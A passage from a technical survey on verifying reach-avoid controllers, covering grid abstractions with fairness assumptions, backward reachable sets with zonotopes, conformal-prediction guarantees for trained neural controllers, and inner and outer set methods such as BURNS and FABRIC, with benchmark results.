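Random noise justifies this assumption if the probability of leaving the cell is at least some fixed ε > 0 from every state in it. Without a common lower bound, the system might never leave, even if it could leave at any step. For example, if a system still in the cell leaves with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it stays forever with probability 1/2. Majumdar and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the bound.

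Assuming fairness can change the answer for the earlier room with a half-cancelling controller. If the weather always pushes the temperature upward, a deviation of 1.2 degrees never falls to 1. If the weather's push is random and uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 degrees, independently at each step, the deviation has at least a 90% chance of entering the goal at every step. But a steady error in the model can have the same effect as weather that always pushes upward, and then a proof of arrival that assumes fairness would be wrong.

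Fairness guarantees that the system eventually reaches the goal with probability one, but not that it does so within T steps. The game records which cells the noise can reach but not how often it reaches them, so it does not distinguish a move with probability 1/100 from one with probability 1/1,000,000. To succeed with 95% probability, the first needs about 300 attempts and the second about 3 million.

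A deadline requires numerical probabilities. One option is an interval Markov decision process, a graph that gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of each move. *DARSY* (2026) describes a software tool that builds these graphs from data and finds policies with guaranteed bounds on their probability of success. It reports that no general-purpose tool for such work existed before.

If the controller loses the game from some cell, a successful policy may still exist. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) makes this point about one-sided abstractions in general, and adds that abstractions that can settle the question either way usually require the system to be stable in a strong sense. Majumdar and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by solving a second game in which the controller also chooses the adversary's moves. If the controller loses even this game from a cell,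 no policy using the available inputs can succeed from there with probability one. Cells from which it loses only the first game remain undecided.

### What more data changes

Sağlam and colleagues prove that a new sample can only tighten the bounds on f. Outer sets can therefore only shrink, while inner sets and the set of winning cells can only grow. A policy that wins from a cell still wins from that cell after more samples are added.

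A larger inner set cannot help the adversary, though this is less obvious because it puts another cell on every list. That cell was already in the outer set, so the adversary could already include it and now only loses the option of leaving it out.

Sağlam and colleagues' test robot moves on a plane and must repeatedly return to a goal while avoiding obstacles. Its 36 inputs combine four speeds with nine directions. Each step moves it by 1 or 2 units, plus noise of up to 1.5 units in each coordinate. In one experiment, the robot started with little data about any of the five rooms of an apartment. The team then added data one room at a time, and each room in turn joined the winning region. Updating the previous solution took 12 to 19 seconds per room, while solving the game from scratch took 79 to 173 seconds.

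In another experiment, they assigned poor data to randomly chosen areas of a grid, then improved the data and measured both methods. These are six of the 15 cases:

| Grid | Areas with poor data | Updating | Solving again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 5 | 0.09 s | 40.07 s |
| 25 × 25 | 15 | 0.10 s | 40.12 s |
| 25 × 25 | 20 | 29.31 s | 40.14 s |
| 35 × 35 | 40 | 0.22 s | 121.44 s |
| 35 × 35 | 50 | 373.48 s | 121.66 s |
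| 45 × 45 | 75 | 0.42 s | 256.35 s |

Updating took less than half a second in 12 cases, but in one it took three times as long as starting from scratch. Updating raises ranks from their old values until they stop changing, so it probably loses its speed advantage when new data change the ranks of many cells.

These results concern computing time and the size of the winning region, not how long the robot takes to reach the goal. The robot is also easier to steer than Sun and Shoukry's because it can choose a new direction at every step.

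### Self-loops and steps of different lengths

Fairness also deals with the self-loops that can block a proof of arrival. If the inner set contains a cell of lower rank, the state cannot stay in its current cell forever. Without noise, the designer needs another way to rule out these loops. *Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications* (2011) distinguished self-loops that a designer can eliminate from those that must remain.

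Peper and colleagues delete loops after showing that the system leaves the cell. They got their best results with graphs built from samples. Deleting the loops raised the share of good cells they could verify from 24% to 63% for the wheeled robot, and from 90% to 93.3% for a trained neural network that drives a car up a steep hill. Both results have only the statistical guarantee of the sampled graphs.

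*Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (Janssens, Banse and colleagues, 2025) avoids many loops by letting the controller choose how long to hold each input. In the earlier line example, a state that moves down by 0.6 per step may still be in [2, 3) after one step. If the controller holds the input twice as long, the state moves down by 1.2 and must leave the cell. But from [1, 2), the longer step could carry the state past the goal to −0.2, so the controller also needs short steps.

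Longer steps reduce a second kind of error. After each step, the abstraction records only which cell the state is in, not where in that cell, so the set of possible positions grows too fast. In an illustration by Janssens and colleagues, two short steps with the same input lead to 12 possible cells, three of which touch an obstacle. A single step twice as long leads to only four, none of which touch an obstacle.

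To choose the input u and its duration τ, they compute a worst-case cost V for each cell q. V is zero at the goal, and elsewhere

V(q) = the minimum over (u, τ) of [cost of (u, τ) + the largest V among the possible next cells].

Every move has a positive cost, so V falls at every step. The chosen move cannot have a self-loop, because V(q) would then have to be larger than itself. If the cost is time, V is also an upper bound on the arrival time, which the fair game cannot provide.

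Janssens and colleagues tested the method on a frictionless pendulum that must swing from hanging down to nearly upright. They found no controller when they used only one step length, whether 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 seconds, but they found one when all five were available. For a vehicle in a maze, 0.3 seconds was the only single step length that worked, with a guaranteed arrival time of 138.6 seconds. Combining steps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds reduced this to 97.2 seconds. The vehicle used long steps where it had room and short ones for tight turns.

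For steps of up to 1.9 seconds, the computed outer sets were too large. With the next cells estimated from samples instead, the worst-case time fell to 94.1 seconds, but this figure is not a guarantee because samples can miss a possible move.

Long steps also raise the risk of a collision between steps. In 1.9 seconds at full speed, the vehicle can drive about 1.9 units across a maze roughly 10 units wide, far enough to pass through a thin wall.

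### The cost of a policy made on a grid

Both methods produce a table, not a neural network, that lists an input for every cell, so no training step can invalidate the guarantee. However, the input is constant within each cell. A formula u = Kx + b could reduce the spread of next states, so the inner set would need less noise.

The tables also become large. Even for that robot, which has only two state variables, the 45 × 45 grid of 2,025 cells produces a game graph with about 1.2 million nodes. Sağlam and colleagues acknowledge that grid-based methods are hard to extend to systems with many variables.

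The table's guarantee would not extend to a network trained to imitate it, because the bounds on f use only samples with exactly the same control input, and the network's output can fall between the table's 36 inputs. To extend the guarantee, the designer would also need a limit on how fast f changes with the control input. They would then have to compute the outer and inner sets for every control input the network might give in a cell, and check that these sets still satisfy the conditions for safety and progress.

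## A car trained to follow backward reachable sets

A grid covers the whole state space, but a controller for a car following a single route only has to handle the states near that route. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) compute backward reachable sets around a single planned path, then train neural networks to steer the car from each set into the next.

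Their example is a Dubins car, which has the same position and heading as Sun and Shoukry's wheeled robot. Here, though, the controller sets the speed v as well as the turning rate r:

p₁′ = p₁ + 0.05 v cos θ + w₁

p₂′ = p₂ + 0.05 v sin θ + w₂

θ′ = θ + 0.05 r + w₃

At each step, the disturbance w can move the car by up to 0.001 in each position coordinate and turn it by up to 0.005 radians. The car must avoid the obstacles, stay inside an operating area and be in the target at step N.

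### From a planned path to a chain of sets

Xu and colleagues build the sets as follows:

1. Plan a nominal trajectory, a sequence of states x̄₀, …, x̄_N and inputs ū₀, ū₁ and so on that would take the car safely to the target if there were no disturbance. They use a standard planner that grows a tree of random moves.
2. Put a box around each nominal state that is clear of the obstacles, and a box of allowed inputs around each nominal input.
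3. Inside these boxes, replace the car's equations with a linear approximation and bound its error.
4. Start from a box inside the target and work backward. At each step, shrink the next set to absorb the disturbance and the linearisation error. Then find states near the path from which some allowed input leads into the shrunken set.

The linearisation error can matter more than the disturbance. At a nominal heading of 0 and a nominal speed of 4, the linear approximation of the sideways movement, 0.05 v sin θ, is 0.2θ. If the boxes allow headings up to 0.1 radians and speeds up to 5, the true movement can be 0.025 when the approximation gives 0.020. This error of 0.005 is five times the largest sideways disturbance. Doubling the size of both boxes roughly quadruples the error. Larger boxes leave room for larger sets but force the method to shrink each set more, so Xu and colleagues optimise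 the sizes of the boxes and the sets together.

Each backward set is a zonotope, which consists of a centre c plus every combination of some fixed vectors, called generators, with coefficients between −1 and 1:

Z = {c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1}.

In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram, and more generators give a polygon with more sides. Zonotopes are popular in forward reachability because they keep the calculations fast. A linear map multiplies the centre and the generators, and adding two zonotopes combines their generators.

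Working backward also requires subtraction, since the target has to shrink by the disturbance, but the difference of two zonotopes may not be a zonotope. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems*, avoid this problem by enclosing the disturbance in a zonotope made of shortened copies of the target's generators. Subtracting that zonotope only shortens the target's generators. For example, suppose the target has generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the disturbance is at most 0.1 in each coordinate. One tenth of each of the first two generators covers the disturbance, so the shrunken target has generators (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (1, 1).

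If the enclosure is larger than the disturbance, the target shrinks more than necessary, so the result is still an inner set. According to Yang and Ozay, the exact calculation with general polyhedra is typically limited to about four state variables. *Safe Tracking Control of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems Using Backward Reachable Sets* (Serry, Yang and colleagues, 2024) developed the version for nonlinear systems that Xu and colleagues use.

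Call the resulting sets Λ₀, Λ₁, …, Λ_N. By Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues, all the sets before the last are clear of the obstacles, the last lies inside the target, and

for every x in Λₖ there is an allowed u such that f(x, u) + w ∈ Λₖ₊₁ for every disturbance w.

Here f(x, u) is the next state without the disturbance. So each set is an inner approximation of the next set's controllable predecessor. A controller that always chose such an input would take the car safely from any state in Λ₀ to the target at step N.

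Serry and colleagues' controller looks for such an input by solving an optimisation problem at every step. This takes time while the car is moving, and the problem may have no solution if the car starts outside the sets. Xu and colleagues replace the optimisation with neural networks, which need only simple arithmetic once trained.

### Training the networks to aim for the next set

Each time step has its own small network, which computes

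u = ūₖ + Rₖ tanh(Mₖ[(x − x̄ₖ) ∘ hₖ(x − x̄ₖ)]).

Here hₖ stands for several layers, most of them with ReLUs, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the matrix Mₖ, the scaling factors Rₖ and the weights in hₖ.

When the car is exactly on the nominal path, x − x̄ₖ is zero, so the output is the nominal input ūₖ. Near the path, hₖ is almost constant, and the network acts like a linear feedback controller with learned gains. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction to ūₖ never exceeds the size of Rₖ. The controller then clips any input that is still outside the allowed range.

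The training loss measures how far the next state, before any disturbance, would be from the centre of the next set. It expresses this distance in terms of the generators of Λₖ₊₁ after shrinking by the disturbance, and takes the largest coefficient, d. At the centre, d is 0. If d is at most 1, the next state lies inside the shrunken set, so no disturbance can push it out of Λₖ₊₁. For each training state, the main part of the loss is

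d + 0.1 exp(max(d − 1, 0)),

and a much smaller term discourages large values of Rₖ.

For each time step, Xu and colleagues sample 100 states from Λₖ, 40 uniformly and 60 near the edge, where the car is harder to bring back to the path. They train on 70 of these states and use the other 30 to decide when to stop. When computing the sets, they make the disturbance slightly larger than necessary to leave the networks some room for error.

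### A good input exists, but the network may not choose it

Theorem 1 concerns only the available inputs, so a trained network may still send some states in Λₖ outside Λₖ₊₁, even though a better input exists for each of them.

The loss allows this because it averages over the training states. Suppose a change to the weights reduces d from 0.6 to 0.3 at two states but raises it from 0.9 to 1.4 at a third. The total loss over the three states falls by about 0.05, so training pushes the weights towards this change, even though the car may now miss the next set from the third state. The exponential term does little to prevent this, because it makes the loss only about 10% steeper just above d = 1.

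Even if d is below 1 at every training state, the car could still miss from states between them. Each network has about 3,400 adjustable numbers and is trained on only 70 states. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained controller has no formal guarantee of safe tracking.

The car is therefore not guaranteed to stay safe or to reach its goal. In Sun and Shoukry's method, by contrast, weight projection keeps the robot safe even if training goes badly.

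### The car's test runs

The car drives in an area 5 units long and 2 wide with three rectangular obstacles. Its speed ranges from −8 to 8, so it can stop or reverse, and it can turn at up to 5 radians per second in either direction. To reach the target, the car must enter a 1.5 by 0.5 unit region in one corner with its heading within 36 degrees of straight ahead (θ = 0).

Xu and colleagues trained a controller for each of three starting points. Each controller took seven to nine minutes to train on a laptop processor. Two of the starting points must be misprints, since one is inside an obstacle and the other is outside the operating area. The third starting point is (1, 1) with heading 0. From there, the car has to drive through a 0.5-unit-wide gap between two obstacles and then pass above the third obstacle.

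They simulated 1,000 runs for each controller, with random starting states in Λ₀ and random disturbances. All 3,000 runs avoided the obstacles and reached the target. The disturbances came from ranges three times as wide as the stated limits, so the tests were harder than the conditions Theorem 1 covers. Each run took less than 0.03 seconds to simulate.

They then enlarged Λ₀ for one controller by 10%, 20% and 30% in every direction and ran another 1,000 simulations for each size. All of these runs succeeded too. With the 30% enlargement, about 54% of the possible starting states are outside the original Λ₀.

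They also compared a trained controller with Serry and colleagues' optimisation-based one from one starting state outside Λ₀. The optimisation found no input that would lead into Λ₁, while the trained controller reached the target. The trained controller's success there doesn't contradict the theorem, since Λ₀ is only an inner set. But inside Λ₀, the optimisation-based controller has a guarantee that the trained one lacks.

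The experiments do not show how much the backward sets helped, because Xu and colleagues did not train a comparison network to return to the nominal path without using the shapes of the sets. Such a network might have done as well on this car.

### What 1,000 successful runs prove

Xu and colleagues turn the test runs into a statistical guarantee with conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to bound the next one. Each run gets a score for how badly it failed. They draw an obstacle-free box, usually larger than Λₖ, around each nominal state. The score adds up the car's distance from these boxes over the run and its distance from the target at the end. A score of zero therefore means the car met the reach-avoid specification at every time step.

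Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain the general method. Suppose the K test runs and one future run are independent and come from the same distribution. The future run is then equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores, if there are no ties. To bound its score with probability at least 1 − δ, the designer sorts the K test scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

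p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

For 99.9% confidence, δ is 0.001. With 1,000 runs, p is 0.999 × 1,001 = 999.999, rounded up to 1,000, so the bound is the highest score. That score was zero, and Xu and colleagues conclude that a future run will succeed with 99.9% confidence. This confidence level requires at least 999 runs.

Xu and colleagues call their procedure "full" conformal prediction, but it matches what Lindemann and colleagues call split conformal prediction, because training ends before the test runs begin. Full conformal prediction would require retraining for every possible outcome.

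The 99.9% is an average over repetitions of the whole test. If a designer repeatedly made 1,000 test runs and then one more, the extra run would score worse than all the others in at most one repetition out of 1,001 on average. A controller can succeed in all 1,000 runs and still have a success rate below 99.9%. One that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of passing them all.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give a formula for a guarantee about one particular controller. If none of the N runs fail, the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

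(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

If all 1,000 runs succeed, ε is about 0.003 at 95% confidence, so the success rate is at least 99.7%. Raising this lower bound to 99.9% would take about 3,000 successful runs. The general formula also allows for failures, and one failure in 1,000 runs would reduce the bound to about 99.5%.

Both kinds of guarantee apply only to runs whose starting states and disturbances are drawn the same way as in the tests. Xu and colleagues drew the starting states uniformly from Λ₀ and the disturbances independently at every step. The tests could easily miss a small corner of Λ₀ that always led to a crash, and the guarantees would not apply to a driver who always started there.

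A steady side wind would also differ from the tests, which drew disturbances independently and uniformly from their range. The chance that 20 draws in a row fall in the top quarter of the range is about one in a trillion, so the test runs almost certainly included nothing like a steady wind. Theorem 1 covers such a wind within the stated limits, but only for a controller that chooses the right inputs.

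Lindemann and colleagues describe versions of conformal prediction that allow for differences between test and real conditions. The designer must know an upper limit on the size of the difference, and if the difference is large, the resulting bound may be infinite and so give no information.

Xu and colleagues quantify the probability that the car reaches its goal, which Sun and Shoukry did not do in 2021. The figure applies only to starting states near one planned path, so a trip that starts elsewhere needs a new path, new backward reachable sets and new networks.

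### Making the guarantee certain again

Xu and colleagues say that existing verification tools could in principle check the trained controller, but only for systems with few state variables and few time steps. The backward sets may remove the limit on time steps, because a designer could check each step separately, testing whether the network for step k sends every state in Λₖ into the shrunken version of Λₖ₊₁. If all N checks pass, the car arrives safely from every state in Λ₀. As in Sun and Shoukry's Theorem 10, errors do not build up over the run, because each check starts from a known set.

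A designer could also test each of the network's inputs just before the car uses it. If the input gives d ≤ 1, the controller applies it. Otherwise, the controller solves an optimisation problem to find an input that leads into the next set. Theorem 1 guarantees that such an input exists. Safe arrival from Λ₀ would then be certain, as long as the model and the disturbance limits are right, and the slower optimisation would run only when the network's input failed the test.

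Another approach is to include the worst case in the training loss. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, bound the controller's behavior over a whole region of states instead of sampling the region. If their loss falls to zero or below, the system is contracting there, meaning that paths that stay in the region approach each other exponentially fast. They trained and certified a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in less than ten minutes. Contraction helps a vehicle follow a planned path, but it doesn't by itself keep the vehicle inside the region or away from obstacles. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also combines training with verification, using zonotopes.

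### Correcting a network without retraining it

Zhang, Winn and colleagues, in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, leave the network unchanged and add a second input to correct it. Their system follows

x′ = f(x) + Cπ(x) + Bu,

where π is a ReLU network that is already trained. It can be an existing controller or a learned part of the model. An optimiser chooses u, and the guarantee depends on this choice.

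The method computes the backward sets with constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose coefficients must also satisfy linear equations. The intersection of two constrained zonotopes is always a constrained zonotope, which is not true of ordinary zonotopes. One constrained zonotope can also represent exactly the pairs (x, π(x)) for one linear region of a ReLU network, so a finite collection of them can represent the whole network exactly.

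The remaining part of the system, f, may be nonlinear, so Zhang and colleagues linearise it and shrink the target by a bound on the linearisation error. *Efficient Backward Reachability Using the Minkowski Difference of Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) had already used this technique for nonlinear systems without a network.

For each number of steps K, the result is an inner and an outer approximation of the set of states from which some sequence of corrections takes the system into the target at step K.

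The car starts from a state in the inner set, and at each step the optimiser finds the smallest correction that puts the next state in the next backward set. The current state is known, so f(x) and π(x) are fixed numbers and the problem is convex, and it always has a solution because of how the sets were constructed. This closes the gap that Xu and colleagues leave open, because the optimiser has to choose an input that works. But the model contains no disturbance and the task has no obstacles, so the guarantee covers only reaching the goal, and only if the model is exact.

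The example is another Dubins car, which moves 0.1 units per step. A network with two hidden layers of five neurons sets the car's turning rate by imitating a predictive controller, and the optimiser can change that rate by up to 0.5. The target is a square 0.1 units wide with a narrow range of headings. With three steps, all simulated paths from sampled states in the inner set reached the target.

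In a ten-step example, the car missed the target with the network alone but reached it with the corrections. However, the printed starting point is 1.9 units from the target, and the car can travel only 1 unit in ten steps, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

The number of constrained zonotopes can grow quickly because ten hidden neurons have up to 1,024 on-off patterns, and each backward step can split every existing zonotope. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only a well-spaced sample of the zonotopes. This makes the inner set smaller, but the guarantee still holds for every zonotope kept.

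## Checking a finished controller backward from its goal

If a trained network already drives the system to its goal, the designer only needs to prove that it does, not correct it at every step. A backward proof needs a set containing only states that are guaranteed to reach the goal. This set is difficult to compute because neural networks, though easy to run forward, are hard to invert.

### Why a network does not run in reverse

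Going backward through a neural network layer by layer can produce an infinitely large set of inputs, and *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. If a ReLU outputs zero, its input could have been zero or any negative number, so the output does not determine the input. The weight matrices may also have no inverse, in which case different inputs to a layer give the same output.

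The states that lead to a target can also form separate regions. Suppose the system is x′ = x + u and the controller has a single ReLU, u = −2 max(0, x). If x is negative, the neuron is off and the state stays where it is. If x is positive, u is −2x and the state moves to −x. The next state is therefore always −|x|. If the goal is [−2, −1], the states in [−2, −1] and [1, 2] are the only ones that end up in it after one step. States between −1 and 1 never reach the goal, because they stop moving after at most one step while still outside it.

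Each linear region of a ReLU network can add a piece of its own, so a large network may have far more than two.

### Why outer sets cannot prove arrival

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid inverting the network by analysing it only in the forward direction. For a system with linear dynamics, one backward step works as follows:

1. Ignore the network and find a box that contains every state from which some allowed input leads into the target.
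2. Over that box, bound the network's output from below and above by two linear functions of the state.
3. Find the smallest box that contains every state from which some input between the two bounds leads into the target.

In the example, suppose x always stays between −6 and 3, and allowed inputs range from −6 to 6. Step 1 then rules nothing out. Over this range, the ReLU's output lies between 0 and (x + 6)/3, so the next state lies between x/3 − 4 and x. That range overlaps the goal for every x from −2 to 3, so step 3 returns [−2, 3]. This outer set contains both pieces of the true set, along with many states that never reach the goal.

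Outer sets are suited to obstacles, and backward analysis can prove that a robot avoids an obstacle in some cases where forward analysis can't. The 2022 papers describe a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on exactly where it starts. A forward analysis that uses one convex set per time step can't prove that the robot is safe, because the set has to cover both routes and the space between them, which includes the obstacle. The obstacle's backward sets don't overlap the starting area, which proves that the robot is safe.

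The extra states invalidate a proof that the system reaches its goal. Even the smallest interval that contains both pieces, [−2, 2], includes 0, where the state never moves, and the system never reaches the goal from half of the points in this interval.

The earlier backward method of Everett and colleagues computes inner sets instead. It includes a state only if every input between the two linear bounds leads into the target. With the bounds above, no state in the example meets this condition, because the next state's range lies inside the goal only if x is both at least 6 and at most −1. The bounds are valid but so loose that the inner set is empty, even though the network takes every state in both pieces to the goal.

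Rober and colleagues extended the outer sets to nonlinear dynamics. They replace each nonlinear function, such as a sine, with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. The calculation then becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU needs one variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the program can represent the network exactly.

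### Growing inner sets around states that arrive

Until recently, no method computed inner sets for nonlinear systems controlled by a neural network. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) computes them by adapting a method from research on image classifiers. To test whether a classifier is robust, researchers start from a picture that it labels "cat" and find the smallest change that could alter the label. With any smaller change, the classifier still labels the picture "cat".

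BURNS applies the same idea to states that reach the goal in k steps:

1. Replace the dynamics with piecewise-linear bounds, so that each state has a range of possible next states that includes the true one.
2. Simulate states from a chosen region until one of them reaches the goal in k steps.
3. Solve a MILP to find the nearest state with a possible path that is outside the goal after k steps.
4. Keep all the states that are closer than that one.

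Every state kept in step 4 must reach the goal, because any that didn't would have been a closer failure than the one found. Sidrane and Tumova use a distance measure that makes these states form a square or a cube. They repeat the process from other simulated states and take the union of the results.

The proof still holds with the loose dynamics because the extra next states they allow can only add failures. Added failures can bring the nearest failure closer, which shrinks the set. An outer approximation of the dynamics therefore gives an inner approximation of the backward set.

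In the example with two pieces, suppose x = 1.4 reaches the goal in simulation. The nearest failures begin 0.4 away, at x = 1, so the method keeps [1, 1.8]. Starting from x = −1.5, it keeps [−2, −1]. These two intervals cover 90% of the states that reach the goal, and neither includes the gap.

The solver must finish its search, or at least report a guaranteed lower bound on the distance. If it stops early, it may have missed a closer failure, and the set would then be too large.

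The designer must then check whether all starting states lie inside the union of the boxes. A state is outside an n-dimensional box if it violates at least one of the box's 2n inequalities, so a second MILP can search for a starting state outside every box. If there is none, every starting state reaches the goal. Different states may arrive at different times, because the union includes boxes for every number of steps up to the deadline.

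Sidrane and Tumova tested the method on a robot that moves in the plane at constant speed. A network with three layers of 10 neurons chooses its heading, and the goal is a rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit high. They computed inner sets for seven steps, with three different numbers of boxes per step, and estimated the coverage from random samples.

| Boxes per step | Total time | Arriving states covered, all steps | Arriving states covered, step 7 | First starting area verified? |
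|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 min | 59% | 34% | no |
| 15 | 8.5 min | 88% | 64% | yes |
| 25 | 13.2 min | 94% | 80% | yes |

Each check of a starting area took less than 0.1 seconds. A second starting area, slightly farther from the goal, failed the check at every setting. Failing the check doesn't by itself prove that the robot misses the goal from there, because even 25 boxes per step leave out some states from which the robot reaches it.

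The seventh step took more than half of the total time. The program for step k contains k copies of the network and the dynamics, so it eventually becomes too large to solve. The method also checks only whether the system reaches the goal, so avoiding obstacles needs a separate proof.

### Tightening the outer set

Akinwande and colleagues compute both inner and outer sets for nonlinear systems with a bounded disturbance. They first compute an outer set with an algorithm called DRiPy. For each state variable, DRiPy solves one MILP to find the smallest value among states that may enter the target, and another to find the largest. These limits form a box.

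The first pass has to bound the dynamics over the whole operating domain, so the bounds are loose and the box is too large. DRiPy then uses this box as the domain for the next pass. The bounds are tighter over a smaller region, so the next box is usually smaller. In the experiments, the algorithm stopped when a pass reduced the volume by less than about 1%, or after ten passes. An earlier method, DRIP, used the same refinement for linear dynamics.

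In the example, the first pass gave [−2, 3]. Over that interval, the ReLU's output lies between x and 0.6x + 1.2, so the next state lies between −0.2x − 2.4 and −x. This range overlaps the goal only if x is at most 2, so the second pass narrows the interval to [−2, 2]. More passes cannot narrow it further, because any single interval that contains both pieces must also contain the gap between them.

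For several backward steps, DRiPy can compute a box at each step and use it as the next target. This is fast, but each box includes some states outside the true predecessor set, and these errors build up. DRiPy can instead encode all the steps in one program and compute a box only at the end. That gives a tighter result, but the program grows with every step.

### Three ways to guess an inner set

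To find an inner set, Akinwande and colleagues use the outer set to guess a box, then test the box by forward analysis. They accept it only if an outer approximation of all its possible next states lies inside the target. A box that passes is therefore certain to be an inner set, however they chose it.

They have three ways to choose the box:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box toward its centre, by a different factor for each state variable, and searches for the largest box that passes the test. Every attempt needs its own forward analysis.
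- CRISP spreads sample points over the outer box and keeps those whose next states all lie in the target. It then finds the largest box inside the convex hull of these points.
- CLEAN uses the same samples, but looks for the largest box that contains none of the failing ones.

If a box from CRISP or CLEAN fails the test, the algorithm searches again inside that box. After ten failures it returns an empty set.

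In the two-piece example, the outer box [−2, 2] is centred at 0, so every box that SHARP tries contains 0 and fails. CRISP finds good samples in both pieces, and their convex hull spans the gap, so its box fails too. Only CLEAN can isolate a single piece, though its box may extend slightly past the piece's edge, up to the nearest failing sample. The forward test would reject such a box, and CLEAN would then take new samples inside it.

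CRISP has the advantage if the true set is convex, because the convex hull of the good samples then lies inside it and the box fails only if the forward analysis is too loose. CLEAN also needs much more computation when many samples fail, because its program needs yes-or-no variables for each failed sample.

### Meeting partway

The full method, FABRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification), divides the deadline of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. It combines them differently for the two halves of a reach-avoid specification:

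- To prove arrival, it computes an outer set of the states the system can be in after F steps and an inner set of the states that must be in the goal B steps later. The proof succeeds if the first set lies inside the second.
- To prove safety, it checks that none of the forward sets up to step F touches the obstacle. It also checks that the last of them does not touch any of the outer sets computed backward from the obstacle.

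The forward and backward calculations each cover only part of the time before the deadline, so errors build up over fewer steps in each. Backward steps take more computation than forward steps, especially for arrival, where each candidate box needs a separate forward analysis. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use forward analysis for at least three quarters of the steps. They choose the split by hand and leave automatic selection to future work.

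### Results on three benchmarks

The three test systems come from a competition for verification software. TORA is a cart with an actuator, the unicycle is a simple car, and the attitude system is a rotating aircraft. Each system has a small, a medium and a large neural network controller, all trained to imitate a model-predictive controller.

| | TORA | Unicycle | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 4 | 6 |
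| Hidden layers | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Neurons per layer | 50, 100, 200 | 250, 500, 1,000 | 32, 64, 128 |
| Deadline T | 20 steps | 50 steps | 10 steps |
| Split (F + B) | 15 + 5 | 47 + 3 | 8 + 2 |

For the outer sets, Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, the nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues. Each entry gives the time and the volume of the set after five backward steps, where a smaller volume is better.

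| System and controller | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, no refinement | DRiPy, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 1.1 s; 0.144 | 1.6 s; 0.167 | 5.2 s; 0.042 |
| TORA, medium | 1.1 s; 0.139 | 2.6 s; 0.157 | 5.2 s; 0.041 |
| TORA, large | 1.4 s; 0.144 | 2.5 s; 0.166 | 6.7 s; 0.042 |
| Unicycle, small | 5,501 s; 1,840 | 61 s; 151 | 1,898 s; 40 |
| Unicycle, medium | 4,981 s; 1,700 | 55 s; 151 | 125 s; 42 |
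| Unicycle, large | 4,740 s; 1,820 | 101 s; 151 | 1,611 s; 42 |
| Attitude, small | 1,872 s; 373,000 | 78 s; 25,700 | 1,166 s; 125 |
| Attitude, medium | 1,903 s; 373,000 | 91 s; 25,700 | 1,060 s; 125 |
| Attitude, large | 2,257 s; 373,000 | 146 s; 25,700 | 627 s; 125 |

For the attitude system, the HyBReach-MILP set covers 63% of the operating domain by volume, so it rules out little. The refined DRiPy set covers about 0.02%. HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time on the two harder systems, and these timeouts also loosened its bounds.

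The next table compares the inner sets, again after five backward steps. Volumes are in ten-thousandths, and here a larger volume is better.

| System and controller | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 33 s; 6.35 | 7 s; 0.19 | 9 s; 3.82 | 7 s; 0.02 |
| TORA, medium | 33 s; 6.35 | 7 s; 0.19 | 9 s; 3.82 | 7 s; 0.02 |
| TORA, large | 66 s; 4.70 | 11 s; 0.77 | 14 s; 3.84 | 10 s; 0.02 |
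| Unicycle, small | 606 s; none | 158 s; 59 | 137 s; 194 | 50 s; 167 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,524 s; none | 126 s; 59 | 117 s; 343 | 36 s; 147 |
| Unicycle, large | 1,001 s; none | 219 s; 59 | 191 s; 86 | 73 s; 161 |
| Attitude, small | 558 s; none | 18,041 s; 1.31 | 5,297 s; 6.86 | 13,828 s; 4.05 |
| Attitude, medium | failed | 18,528 s; 1.31 | 5,724 s; 6.68 | 14,280 s; 4.47 |
| Attitude, large | failed | 17,834 s; 1.31 | 5,401 s; 6.83 | 13,455 s; 4.05 |

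BURNS found the largest sets for TORA but none with any volume for the other two systems. On the attitude system, it had trouble finding even one state that reaches the goal, because it samples the whole six-dimensional domain. Fifty million samples, the most the computer's memory could hold, were not enough. CRISP and CLEAN sample only the outer set, which is far smaller.

The comparison may be unfair to BURNS. Akinwande and colleagues wrote their own version of it from the published description and report the best of ten attempts, whereas Sidrane and Tumova combine the boxes from all their samples. However, only the new methods check each set by forward analysis before accepting it, while BURNS relies on its proof and the solver.

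The inner sets are small. The unicycle's goal has a volume of 1, while its largest inner set has a volume of 0.034. A small set can still be enough, since it only has to contain the states that the unicycle can be in after the forward steps. The unicycle starts from a set with a volume of 0.00000025.

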